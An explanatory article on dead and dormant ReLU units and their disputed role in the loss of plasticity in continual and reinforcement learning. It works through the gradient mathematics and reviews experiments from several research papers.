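# Dead and dormant ReLU units under changing training tasks, and how they affect a network's ability to keep learning

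## Rectified units, zero gradients and changing tasks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of artificial neural networks. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Kunihiko Fukushima used such units in a layered model of vision in 1969, and they spread through deep learning from about 2010, largely because they take little computation and their slope is 1 for any positive total, however large. Practitioners call a unit dead when its total is negative on every training example. The unit then outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's errors. Training adjusts weights according to how such changes affect the errors, so it leaves a dead unit's weights unchanged.

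It was never obvious how much dead units matter in networks that train once on a fixed dataset. Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, still called the practical relevance of the problem unclear. The question matters more in non-stationary training, where the inputs, the correct answers or both change over time. There the share of dead units often rises, and the network often becomes worse at learning from new data, an effect known as loss of plasticity. Researchers disagree about how the two are connected. Some think inactive units cause the loss, and others think they are one failure among several. A third group thinks gradients would be a better measure than unit outputs, and there is also an argument that inactive units do little harm.

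### One unit, forwards and backwards

Take a single unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, which come either from the data or from the layer below. It has an incoming weight wⱼ for each input and a bias b. Its preactivation is the weighted sum

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and its output is h = max(0, z). The function max(0, z) is the activation function, and its slope at z is the activation derivative, φ′(z). For a ReLU the derivative is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At exactly zero the slope doesn't exist and someone has to choose a value. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, choose zero, and practical implementations, as Lederer notes, seem to work fine with the same choice.

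The output then travels to the next layer through outgoing weights v₁, v₂ and so on. To train the network, one needs to know how the loss L (the number that measures the network's error) would respond to a small change in each weight. Backpropagation computes this with the chain rule, starting at the network's output and working back. Write gₖ for the derivative of L with respect to the preactivation of unit k in the next layer. On one training example, the quantities for our unit are:

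∂L/∂h = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …

∂L/∂z = φ′(z) × ∂L/∂h

∂L/∂wⱼ = xⱼ × ∂L/∂z, and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

∂L/∂vₖ = h × gₖ

When z is negative, the activation derivative is zero, so the second and third lines are zero and the incoming weights and bias get no gradient. The outgoing weights get no gradient either, because their gradient has the output h as a factor, and h is zero. If z is negative on every example, the average gradient is also zero, and neither the bias nor the incoming and outgoing weights change. The unit also sends no error signal to the layer below, because that signal is wⱼ × ∂L/∂z, and ∂L/∂z is zero.

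The two zeros coincide only because a ReLU is flat in the same place where its output is zero. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the contrasting case of a tanh unit, whose S-shaped activation function levels off at −1 and 1. Push its preactivation far enough up and the derivative nearly vanishes while the output stays near 1. Its incoming weights stall, but its outgoing weights can go on learning. (A ReLU that is positive on every input has yet another problem: gradient flows freely, but the unit has become linear.)

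A ReLU unit normally outputs zero on some inputs. If the initial weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, as Rister and Rubin assume, a new unit outputs zero on any given input with probability one half. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two popular image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In layers without skip connections, the probability of a positive output was generally below 0.5 by the end of training, and it tended to be lower in layers closer to the network's output. Such units still learn from the examples on which they are active, and a unit loses its gradient entirely only if it outputs zero on every example.

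### How one step can kill a unit

The simplest training rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch of examples, averages the gradient over the batch, multiplies the average by a learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, 0.5) and bias 0, and receives a batch of two inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 0). Both inputs give a preactivation of 1, so the unit is active on both. Suppose also that the derivative of the loss with respect to the preactivation is +3 for each input, so lowering the unit's output would reduce the loss. The weight gradient is 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3) for the first input and 3 × (2, 0) = (6, 0) for the second, with an average of (4.5, 1.5). The bias gradient is 3 for both. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step subtracts (2.25, 0.75) from the weights and 1.5 from the bias.

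| | Before the step | After the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.75, −0.25) |
| Bias | 0 | −1.5 |
| Preactivation on (1, 1) | 1.0 | −3.5 |
| Preactivation on (2, 0) | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Averaged gradient for the weights | (4.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

The gradient pointed toward a lower output, but the step was too large. The unit's preactivation is now well below zero on both inputs, so its activation derivative is zero and its next gradient will be zero whatever the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights would have become (0.05, 0.35) and the bias −0.3. The preactivations would then be 0.1 and −0.2, and the unit would still learn from the first input.

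Both preactivations fell together because an SGD step on one input also changes the preactivation on others. A step on a single input x′, with derivative δ at the preactivation and learning rate η, changes the preactivation on any other input x by −ηδ(x′·x + 1), where x′·x is the sum of the products of matching components and the 1 comes from the bias. If all inputs are non-negative, as raw pixel values and the outputs of a ReLU layer are, the bracket is at least 1, so the step moves the preactivation in the same direction on every input. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, use the same argument to show that, with non-negative inputs, a positive derivative on one example lowers the unit's mean preactivation over all examples. A negative derivative would raise the preactivation on every input, but only if the unit is active on the example that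 produces the step. Once the preactivation is below zero on all examples, there is no derivative left to raise it.

Many of the relevant experiments use Adam instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and takes a step of roughly

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step size nearly independent of the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001, the unit in the example would lose about 0.001 from each weight and from the bias per step, and its preactivation would fall by 0.003. If the derivative stayed positive and steady, the unit would need about 334 steps to go silent, where SGD at its large learning rate needed one.

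Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. In the common setting, which Nakatsuka and Kubo use, the average of the gradient, m, keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next, and the average of the squares keeps 0.999. When the gradient drops to zero, m fades over a few dozen steps, moving the weights in the old direction by about as much as nine more steps would. A dead unit's weights therefore stop changing immediately under plain SGD, but only after a short delay under Adam or SGD with momentum, which also averages past gradients. During that delay, the unit's pre-activation moves a little further below zero.

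### Dead on a sample and dead on every input

After its one bad step, the unit in the example has two negative weights and a negative bias. Its preactivation is −1.5 or lower on any input with non-negative components, so no such input can activate it. Rister and Rubin show that a unit is silent on all non-negative inputs if and only if neither its bias nor any of its weights is positive. A new unit with random weights and bias drawn symmetrically around zero rarely starts out this way. With ten inputs, the chance is one in 2,048, and it halves with each further input.

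Even this unit would be active on some inputs, such as (−3, 0), which would give it a preactivation of 3.75. The inputs that silence a ReLU with any nonzero weight form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the unit is active on the other side. In this case raw pixels never fall on the active side, but standardized pixels, from which the experimenter has subtracted the mean, might.

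A strict definition of a dead unit therefore has to specify the set of possible inputs. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), a study of how to shrink trained networks without changing what they compute, calls a unit "stably inactive" if it outputs zero on every valid input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the valid inputs are all settings of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, including the many that show nothing recognizable. In the first layer, the check is simple enough to do by hand, because no image can activate a unit if the sum of its bias and positive weights is zero or less. The check is harder in deeper layers, where the possible inputs are whatever the earlier layers can produce, and it becomes an optimization problem.

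Experiments on plasticity use a test that takes less computation. They run a sample of inputs through the network and count a ReLU unit as dead if its output is zero on every input in the sample. The dead fraction is the share of such units in a layer or network. Nakatsuka and Kubo count a unit as dead if its activation derivative is below 10⁻⁶ on all evaluation inputs, so that the test also covers other activation functions. In some of their experiments the sample is the whole training set of the current task, 1,200 images, so the dead units are exactly those that get no gradient from that task. In others it is a fixed set of 2,000 images, and they warn that a unit that is dead on this set is not necessarily permanently dead on all inputs.

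A unit that looks dead may still be able to activate, for two reasons. First, the sample may have missed the inputs that activate it. A unit that fires on one image in a thousand has about a 30% chance of appearing dead on a random sample of 1,200, and about 14% on a sample of 2,000. Second, the unit's inputs may change, because the data change or because the layer below keeps learning. The unit in the worked example cannot recover this way if it sits above another ReLU layer, because its weights are all negative and its inputs are always non-negative. A dead unit with a mix of positive and negative weights could recover.

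Some researchers use a looser criterion than complete inactivity. For one experiment in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report the number of units that are active less than 1% of the time. Percentages of "dead" units from different papers can differ just because the papers use different thresholds.

### Dormant units

The other common count includes units that are only weakly active. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing the average absolute value of its output over a sample of inputs by the mean of those averages across its layer. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at or below τ, a threshold the experimenter picks, and the dormant fraction is the share of units that are τ-dormant.

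Suppose a layer has four units with average absolute outputs of 0, 0.02, 1.00 and 2.98. The layer's mean is 1.00, so each unit's score equals its average absolute output.

| Average absolute output | Score | Dormant at τ = 0 | Dormant at τ = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | no | no |
| 2.98 | 2.98 | no | no |

The dormant fraction is 25% at the first threshold and 50% at the second. (The paper's text has the scores in a layer summing to 1. By its own formula they average 1, and in this layer they sum to 4. The difference matters to anyone choosing τ.)

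At τ = 0, a ReLU is dormant exactly when it is dead, provided that both are judged on the same sample. Sokar and colleagues use this setting when they track how dormancy grows in game-playing agents. When τ is above zero, a unit can be dormant without being dead. The second unit in the table may put out 0.02 on every input, or it may put out 2 on one input in a hundred and nothing on the rest. It gets gradient from every example in the first case and from the rare ones on which it fires in the second. Its low score shows that it contributes little to the next layer on average, though even that depends on its outgoing weights. The score doesn't measure whether the unit can still learn, which is why some researchers prefer scores built from gradients.

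The score is also relative to the layer. If all four outputs shrink a thousandfold, the scores stay the same, even though the layer now transmits almost nothing. If instead only the fourth unit's average output grows, to 38.98, the layer's mean rises to 10 and the third unit's score drops from 1.00 to 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a threshold that Sokar and colleagues also use, the third unit is now dormant, although its own output hasn't changed. If every unit in a layer is dead, the score is zero divided by zero, so the code has to handle that case separately.

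### What plasticity is and how to measure it

*Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes plasticity as a network's ability to change its predictions quickly in response to new information. A network has lost plasticity if, after training on other things, it learns something new less well than a freshly initialized network of the same design.

Loss of plasticity can occur without catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material ruins performance on the old, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. Restarting a network from random weights at every new task erases everything it learned but causes no loss of plasticity. Freezing its weights prevents forgetting, but also stops it from learning.

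Klein and colleagues distinguish trainability, which is whether a network can still fit its training data, from generalizability, which is how well it then performs on unseen data. They cite work on networks that first trained under changing conditions and then moved to a new dataset, where training accuracy stayed high but test accuracy suffered. The zero gradients of dead units most directly affect trainability, so they may not explain why a network fits its new training set perfectly but tests badly.

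Researchers usually measure loss of plasticity by comparing a network that carries its weights into a new task with one that starts from random weights and receives the same training. Klein and colleagues define the loss of plasticity as the final loss of the first network minus that of the second. Nakatsuka and Kubo instead use the gap to scratch, which is the accuracy of the fresh network minus that of the network that kept learning. A positive value means that plasticity was lost under both definitions. Nakatsuka and Kubo's fresh network sees the same examples in the same order, for the same number of updates, with Adam's running averages set to zero. They measure online accuracy by scoring each minibatch just before the network trains on it and averaging over the task, so both faster learning and a better final result raise the score.

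A network can do well on this measure and still be a mediocre learner. On one of the standard task sequences, Nakatsuka and Kubo's unmodified network, trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, ended up 4.1 points ahead of a fresh one, so it had lost no plasticity. But its online accuracy averaged only 75.0% over all tasks. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same design achieved 81.8% early in the sequence, before it deteriorated.

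When training has no distinct tasks, one can test a copy of the network for plasticity without disturbing the original. Lyle and colleagues train each copy for 2,000 steps on an artificial target. They multiply the output of a random network by 100,000 and take the sine, which gives a value close to random for each input. They then shift the target so that it centres on the copy's current average prediction. Without that shift, a fresh network would have an advantage unrelated to plasticity, because its predictions start near zero.

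### The test tasks

Four kinds of training recur in this research. In the first three, experimenters impose a task switch, replacing one set of inputs or targets with another while the weights carry over.

Random-label tasks use the same images throughout but change their labels. Nakatsuka and Kubo fix 1,200 images from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), assign each one of ten labels at random, train the network to memorize the labels, and then draw new ones. In their main CIFAR-10 runs, a task lasts 30,000 updates with 16 images each, or 400 passes through the set. Lyle and colleagues similarly re-randomize the labels of MNIST images. All the tasks are equally hard, and they don't involve generalization because the labels follow no pattern. They are less realistic, however, because nearly everything the network has learned about the labels becomes wrong at once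 at each switch, which seldom happens with real data.

Permuted MNIST, by contrast, keeps the labels the same and applies one fixed random reordering of the pixels to all the images in each task. Dohare and colleagues use up to 800 tasks. Their network sees each of the 60,000 images once per task, one at a time, and gets no signal when the permutation changes. Nakatsuka and Kubo run 500 tasks of 10,000 images. The reordering destroys the spatial layout, so researchers usually use plain fully connected networks.

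Continual ImageNet changes both the images and the classes from task to task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Dohare and colleagues use 1,000 of its classes, scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels. Each task is to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network trains for 250 passes over 1,200 images and is tested on 200 others before moving to the next pair. There are nearly half a million possible pairs, so the supply of tasks is practically endless. Their difficulty stays the same on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy points directly to lost plasticity. Papers differ in how they treat the output layer. Dohare and colleagues set the weights into the two output units to zero at every switch, which they concede is not ideal because it gives the system privileged information about when tasks change. Nakatsuka and Kubo keep a single output layer throughout,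 so their network has to unlearn old answers that the reset would partly erase.

In reinforcement learning, the training task changes without the experimenter having to switch it. An agent acts in an environment, such as an Atari game, and learns from rewards. In the widely used deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The target for an estimate is the reward just received plus a discounted version of the best estimate for the next situation, and that estimate comes from a slightly older copy of the same network. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the best next estimate is 10, the target is 10.9. If training later raises the next estimate to 20, the target for the same experience becomes 20.8. Lyle and colleagues point out that the targets change in this way even if the agent's behaviour and the distribution of its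 inputs are fixed.

In practice the inputs drift as well, since a player sees different parts of the game as it improves. In one experiment, Dohare and colleagues also change the environment itself. A simulated ant-like robot has to walk on a floor whose friction changes every 2 million time steps. They note that the main weakness of such tests is that an agent that learns badly collects worse data, so a poor score may reflect lost plasticity, uninformative experience or both. The image tasks are less like practical use, but they don't have this ambiguity.

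Agents like DQN store their experience in a buffer and draw training batches from it, so the experimenter can decide how much to train on a given amount of play. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN's default is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. Sokar and colleagues also try 0.5, 1 and 2. At a ratio of 2, the network receives eight times the default number of updates for the same amount of play.

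## The case that inactive units cause the loss of learning ability

According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), researchers at first attributed the loss of plasticity to dormant units, which reduce a network's capacity as they accumulate. The argument is that a change in the inputs or targets pushes some units to zero output, where no gradient reaches them, so they are still inactive when the next task begins. The network has to learn that task with the remaining units, loses more of them during training, and starts the following task with even fewer. *SingularClip* (2026), a paper on a method for preserving plasticity, still describes dormant units this way, but as only one of three mechanisms.

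An experiment may support only part of this argument. For example, it might show that changing the targets makes units inactive, but not that inactive units make the next task harder to learn.

### Lasting silence and lost capacity

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the claim that silent units stay silent. It treats each possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If some units have an activation derivative of zero on every input the network meets, gradient descent can't change their incoming weights. Training can then move the network only within the slice of the space where those weights keep their present values, whatever the task and however many steps it runs.

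The theorem assumes that the units stay inactive on the inputs of later tasks too, which is the hardest condition to establish in practice. Joudaki and colleagues also prove a similar result for active units. If several units compute the same value and receive the same error signal, gradient descent keeps them identical, so a network can get stuck with duplicates even if none of its units is dead.

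Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, propose a measure of capacity. On any input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so it needs many patterns to represent a complicated function. They calculate the entropy H of the patterns over the data, in bits, and take 2^H as the effective number of patterns. A unit that is on for half of the inputs can add up to one bit to H, a unit that is on for 1% of them can add at most 0.08 bits, and a dead unit adds nothing.

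Ten independent units, each on half the time, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns. If five die, 32 patterns remain. Real units overlap in what they respond to, so the true numbers are lower. A unit that is always on reduces the count as much as a dead one, because it never changes the pattern. The count doesn't show how many patterns a task requires, and a network with many more patterns than the task requires might lose half its units and learn just as well.

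### Dormancy in game-playing agents

Sokar and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning networks lose the ability to fit new targets even though they seem to have more weights than they need. They trained DQN agents on Atari games and counted dead units (those dormant at τ = 0). In the two games they studied most closely, DemonAttack and Asterix, the dormant fraction rose steadily throughout training. It also rose in other Atari games, in an agent built to learn from very little play, and in agents that control simulated robots. The count was about the same whether they checked the units on 32 inputs or 1,024.

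An agent's inputs and targets both drift, so the rise in dormant units alone doesn't show which one matters. To separate them, Sokar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for 100 passes over the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the original labels, the fraction of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, it rose, with sharp jumps at the shuffles. Because they chose when to shuffle, the timing of the jumps is good evidence that changing the targets silences units. But this comparison doesn't show how well the network learned each new set of labels.

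They ran a related test with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed recording of earlier play, so its behaviour does not affect its inputs. The dormant fraction still grew, but it fell when they replaced the usual moving targets with fixed random ones. They concluded that moving targets are the main source of dormancy and that changing inputs are not a major factor.

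The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The offline test shows that dormancy can grow without drifting inputs, but it does not rule out that drifting inputs contribute. The fixed targets were also random numbers, while the moving ones were estimates of future reward, so stability was not the only difference between them. Permuted MNIST, which changes the inputs but not the labels, also produces many dead units.

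The dormant fraction also depended on how much the agents trained. Sokar and colleagues varied the replay ratio from 0.25 to 2. At higher ratios, more units went dormant and the agents scored worse. Since the experimenters set the ratio, it is reasonable to attribute both effects to the extra training, but this doesn't show that dormancy lowered the scores. A high replay ratio also makes an agent fit its early experience too closely, which other researchers had already blamed for the drop in scores. In these runs, the experimenters also shortened the interval between updates of the older network copy from 8,000 steps to 1,000, so the targets moved more often. Sokar and colleagues wrote that a causal role for dormancy was "difficult to assert conclusively".

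Lowering the learning rate helped only a little. An agent that makes four times as many updates may need a lower rate, and at a replay ratio of 1, cutting it to a quarter reduced dormancy and improved scores. But many units still went dormant, and agents did better with the original learning rate and ReDo, a method that periodically resets dormant units.

The other remedy, doubling or quadrupling the width of every layer, improved scores slightly at most and hardly changed the percentage of dormant units. A layer four times as wide therefore kept about four times as many active units. If the agents had only been short of active units, their scores should have recovered much more than they did, which counts against the simplest version of the capacity argument.

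### A used network against a fresh one

The most direct test of learning ability in Sokar and colleagues' paper compares a previously trained network with a randomly initialized one. They trained an agent on DemonAttack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, which left its network with many dormant units. They then trained both networks in the same way to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher, a DQN agent that played the game well.

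The fresh network kept improving, and its fraction of dormant units stayed level. The used network got worse during training and its dormant fraction kept rising, so it had clearly lost plasticity. This rise is odd if moving targets are the main cause of dormancy, because the targets in this test were fixed. Perhaps a network already in poor condition keeps losing units even after the targets stop moving.

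However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the dormant units. The two networks differed in all their weights, and 40 million frames of training change a network in many ways besides making units dormant. A better comparison would use two copies of the same trained network and revive the dormant units in only one. ReDo is closer to that design, and it raised scores on Atari, but resetting a unit changes more than its activity.

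### Thousands of tasks in a row

In reinforcement learning, there is also the problem that a poor learner collects poor data. Dohare and colleagues avoided this problem by using long sequences of image tasks. On Continual ImageNet, they trained a network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and repeated each experiment 30 times with different task sequences. With a learning rate of 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks, but its accuracy then fell below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. With lower learning rates, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and by task 2,000 it was only slightly higher than the linear network's.

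*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), reported a drop in accuracy from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%. The final version, published in *Nature*, gives up to 88% for the early tasks and describes the usual end point as "near or below the linear baseline". The linear network used as the baseline can't deteriorate in this experiment, because it consists only of the output layer, which the experimenters reset at every task switch. By the end, therefore, the deep network's hidden layers gave it little or no advantage.

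To investigate why plasticity was lost, Dohare and colleagues turned to Permuted MNIST, where experiments take far less computation. They reasoned that only the weights differ between the start of the first task and the start of a later one, so small random weights must have some useful property that training destroys. They used a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each. Before every task, they counted its dead units on a random sample of 2,000 images.

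Accuracy improved over the first tasks and then declined steadily, while the number of dead units increased. With a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Width mattered more here than for the Atari agents. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, which fits the capacity argument, though even a network with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Accuracy also fell when the pixels changed places only once every million examples.

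Dohare and colleagues add that a dead unit in the first layer stays dead forever in this task because all the inputs are positive (strictly, they range from 0 to 1). Their reason isn't quite enough to guarantee this. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are always blank, so the weights attached to them don't affect whether a unit is dead. When the pixels change places, those inputs can become nonzero, and if their weights are large and positive, the unit may become active again. A unit is certain to stay inactive if its bias and positive weights add up to zero or less, but a dead unit doesn't have to meet that condition.

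Two other things changed along with the number of dead units. One was the average size of the weights, which kept growing. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions then makes very slow progress in the shallow ones. This could slow learning even in a network with no dead units.

### Effective rank

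The other change was a fall in effective rank, a measure of how varied the outputs of a layer are. To compute it, one runs a sample of inputs through the network and puts the outputs of a layer into a matrix Φ, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of the independent patterns in the matrix. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

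erank(Φ) = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

If all the patterns are equally strong, the effective rank equals their number. If one dominates, it is close to 1.

For their larger experiments, Dohare and colleagues use a different measure, which they call stable rank. It is the smallest number of singular values, starting with the largest, that make up more than 99% of the total. The two measures can disagree widely, as a layer of four units shows:

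| Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 94, 2, 2, 2 | 1.3 | 4 |

A dead unit fills its column with zeros, so neither measure can exceed the number of live units. The second row shows the highest values possible for a layer with one dead unit out of four. But a low effective rank doesn't imply that any units have died, because all four units in the third row may be alive and produce nearly the same output.

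Dohare and colleagues suggest that effective rank falls because each task leaves behind a solution that uses few independent patterns, and the next task starts from there. The link between rank and dormancy looks modest in Atari agents. Sokar and colleagues measured rank in a layer of 512 units after training on DemonAttack and found a rank of 449 in the ordinary agent and 471 in one whose dormant units they had reset. Their threshold measure, which is like stable rank, may understate the difference.

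### "One of the causes"

Dohare and colleagues call dead units "one of the causes" of the loss of plasticity and write that dead units, growing weights and falling effective rank each explain part of it. They call dead units a cause because methods that stop units from dying also reduce the loss of plasticity. One such method is their own, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units.

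They also tried five existing methods on Permuted MNIST. L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Shrink and Perturb does the same and adds a little random noise to every weight. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and online normalization rescales the outputs of each layer. The fifth was the Adam optimizer. The table compares each with plain SGD.

| Method | Dead units | Weights | Effective rank | Plasticity |
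| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 regularization | kept increasing | stopped growing | lower | smaller loss |
| Shrink and Perturb | fewer | stopped growing | lower | almost no loss |
| Dropout | similar | similar | similar | greater loss |
| Online normalization | fewer at first, then more | kept growing | higher at first, then lower | better at first, then worse |
| Adam | early rise to about 60% | similar | large early drop | severe loss |

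The results for Adam and online normalization fit the view that dead units cause the loss of learning ability, since accuracy was poor when many units were dead. L2 regularization fits less well, because it reduced the loss of learning ability even though units kept dying. Dropout is even harder to explain, because it made the loss of learning ability worse without much effect on any of the three measurements, and Dohare and colleagues conclude that there must be other possible causes. The success of Shrink and Perturb is consistent with the view, but it can't be credited to the surviving units alone because the method also keeps the weights small.

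The same changes appeared together in larger networks. In one experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five classes of CIFAR-100 photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate until about 40 classes, but with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Over the same period, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose quickly and the stable rank fell.

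Dohare and colleagues also trained the simulated ant on a floor with constant friction, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units went dormant. Researchers usually end such experiments at around 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little notice. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to forgetting, since the ant lost its ability to walk well, and partly to lost plasticity, since it couldn't learn to walk again.

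### Support since 2025

Later work still links inactive units with poor learning, though often in weaker terms. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the fraction of dormant units as "an indicator of plasticity". In Atari agents with networks four times the usual width, they found most of the dormant units in the fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional layers. When they averaged each convolutional feature map (a grid of outputs from one filter) into a single number, fewer units went dormant and scores improved. But the averaging also removed most of the weights between the convolutional and fully connected layers, so the better scores may have had little to do with dormancy.

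*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes dormancy part of a broader theory based on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example would change the network's prediction on another. A dead unit's weights contribute nothing to this matrix. When the matrix loses rank, the network can no longer adjust its predictions independently, and Wu and colleagues use this to explain why resetting dormant units helps. They also describe a problem that doesn't depend on dead units. As an agent's stored experience accumulates, new experience makes up a smaller share of it and produces a weaker gradient.

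The clearest correlation comes from *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), which compares networks whose activation functions have different slopes for negative inputs. Networks with a larger fraction of dead units tended to have lower final accuracy, with a correlation of −0.51, while the correlation between gradient size and accuracy was only −0.11. Networks with less than about 8% dead units reached accuracies of 27–33%, whereas those with more than 25% fell to 20% or lower. A linear relationship with the dead fraction accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and the paper attributes some of the remaining failures to a sharply curved loss. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as a network that Nakatsuka and Kubo trained on Continual ImageNet, which lost no plasticity with 48.6% of its last hidden layer dead.

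A high dormant fraction doesn't always result from training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the dormant fraction of agents trained with PPO rose from task to task in every setting with ReLU networks. Networks produced by evolutionary search, which changes weights without using gradients, kept a roughly constant dormant fraction, about the same as that of an untrained network of the same shape on the same inputs. The increase from a network's starting level is therefore more informative than the final percentage.

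Stronger evidence comes from changing the activity of units directly. Robine and colleagues first confirmed on Continual ImageNet that as accuracy fell under ordinary training, most units became active on almost no inputs. This happened in the later layers, while the first two stayed active. They then added an adjustable offset to every unit's preactivation, raising it if the unit was active too rarely and lowering it if the unit was active too often.

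On the CIFAR-100 task with growing numbers of classes, 50% of the units in the unmodified network were dormant by the end, and the network had lost plasticity. Adding an offset to keep each unit active on between 5% and 95% of inputs raised accuracy above that of networks trained from scratch. This experiment changed unit activity directly, but it doesn't show how much harm the dormant units had done, because the offset also prevented units from being on all the time. On Continual ImageNet, a stricter target of 50% improved accuracy by about one percentage point, but other methods had already prevented most of the loss of plasticity in that network.

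Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, changed the inputs instead. In his Atari agents, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and only the later layers learned. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the first trained layer always receives nearly the same large inputs, and many of its units are off for every screen. When Norton subtracted the average screen, 59 to 63 of the layer's 64 units stayed alive instead of 3 to 6. All the agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did within 50 million on the original screens.

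That is a large improvement in how fast a new network learns one game, but it doesn't show whether a network already trained on one game would learn another better. Subtracting the average also changes the size of the inputs, and centring inputs has long been recommended for speeding up training in general. In Breakout, the same subtraction kept more units alive without clearly improving average training scores. Norton also kept more units alive in Breakout by cutting the layer's learning rate to 1/49 of its usual value. The agents scored lower, but such a low learning rate could slow learning by itself.

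## The case that unit death is one failure among several

A network can lose plasticity while nearly all its units are alive. Dohare and colleagues' results with L2 regularization and dropout had already suggested this, because the number of dead units did not track the network's ability to learn. Some researchers conclude that training can damage a network in several independent ways, and that unit death is only one of them. They accept that a network made up mostly of dead units can't learn, but deny that the number of dead units, or any other single measurement, explains loss of plasticity in general.

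### Correlations that change sign

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested four proposed explanations on reinforcement learning agents in simple environments. The agent sees an image from CIFAR-10 or MNIST and chooses one of ten actions. In the easiest environment, it earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the image's class. A second assigns the images random classes. In a third, the agent earns a reward only for a correct answer on the last class, which it reaches by answering correctly on the others. In the first two environments, the agent's actions don't affect which image comes next, so its inputs don't drift, and the main thing that changes during training is the DQN target.

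They trained 128 DQN agents, varying the environment, the images, the optimizer and the random seed. Every 5,000 steps, they trained copies of the network on ten of their random sine targets and used the final loss to measure plasticity. They compared this loss with the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features (the outputs of a hidden layer) and the share of inactive units.

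Each of the four measures rose with plasticity in one setting and fell as plasticity rose in another. Larger weights were correlated with more loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10, but with slightly less on MNIST. For feature rank and inactive units, the direction of the correlation depended on how the environment gave rewards. All the correlations were weak, and in many settings there was none.

Lyle and colleagues also examined how the copies failed. An optimizer caught in a poor local optimum makes progress for a while and then stops at a high loss. These networks behaved differently. The longer an agent had trained, the shallower and more erratic its learning curves on new targets became. The capacity argument predicts something closer to a plateau, because a network with too few live units can't represent the target however long it trains. (Over only 2,000 steps, though, a very slow descent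 and a plateau can look alike.)

One experiment tested whether any move away from carefully chosen starting weights makes a network harder to train. It compared gradient descent with a random walk that started from the same weights and took steps of the same length in random directions. The steepest curvature of the loss increased in both cases, but much faster under gradient descent. Only gradient descent led to conflicting gradients between examples, so that reducing the error on one raised it on another.

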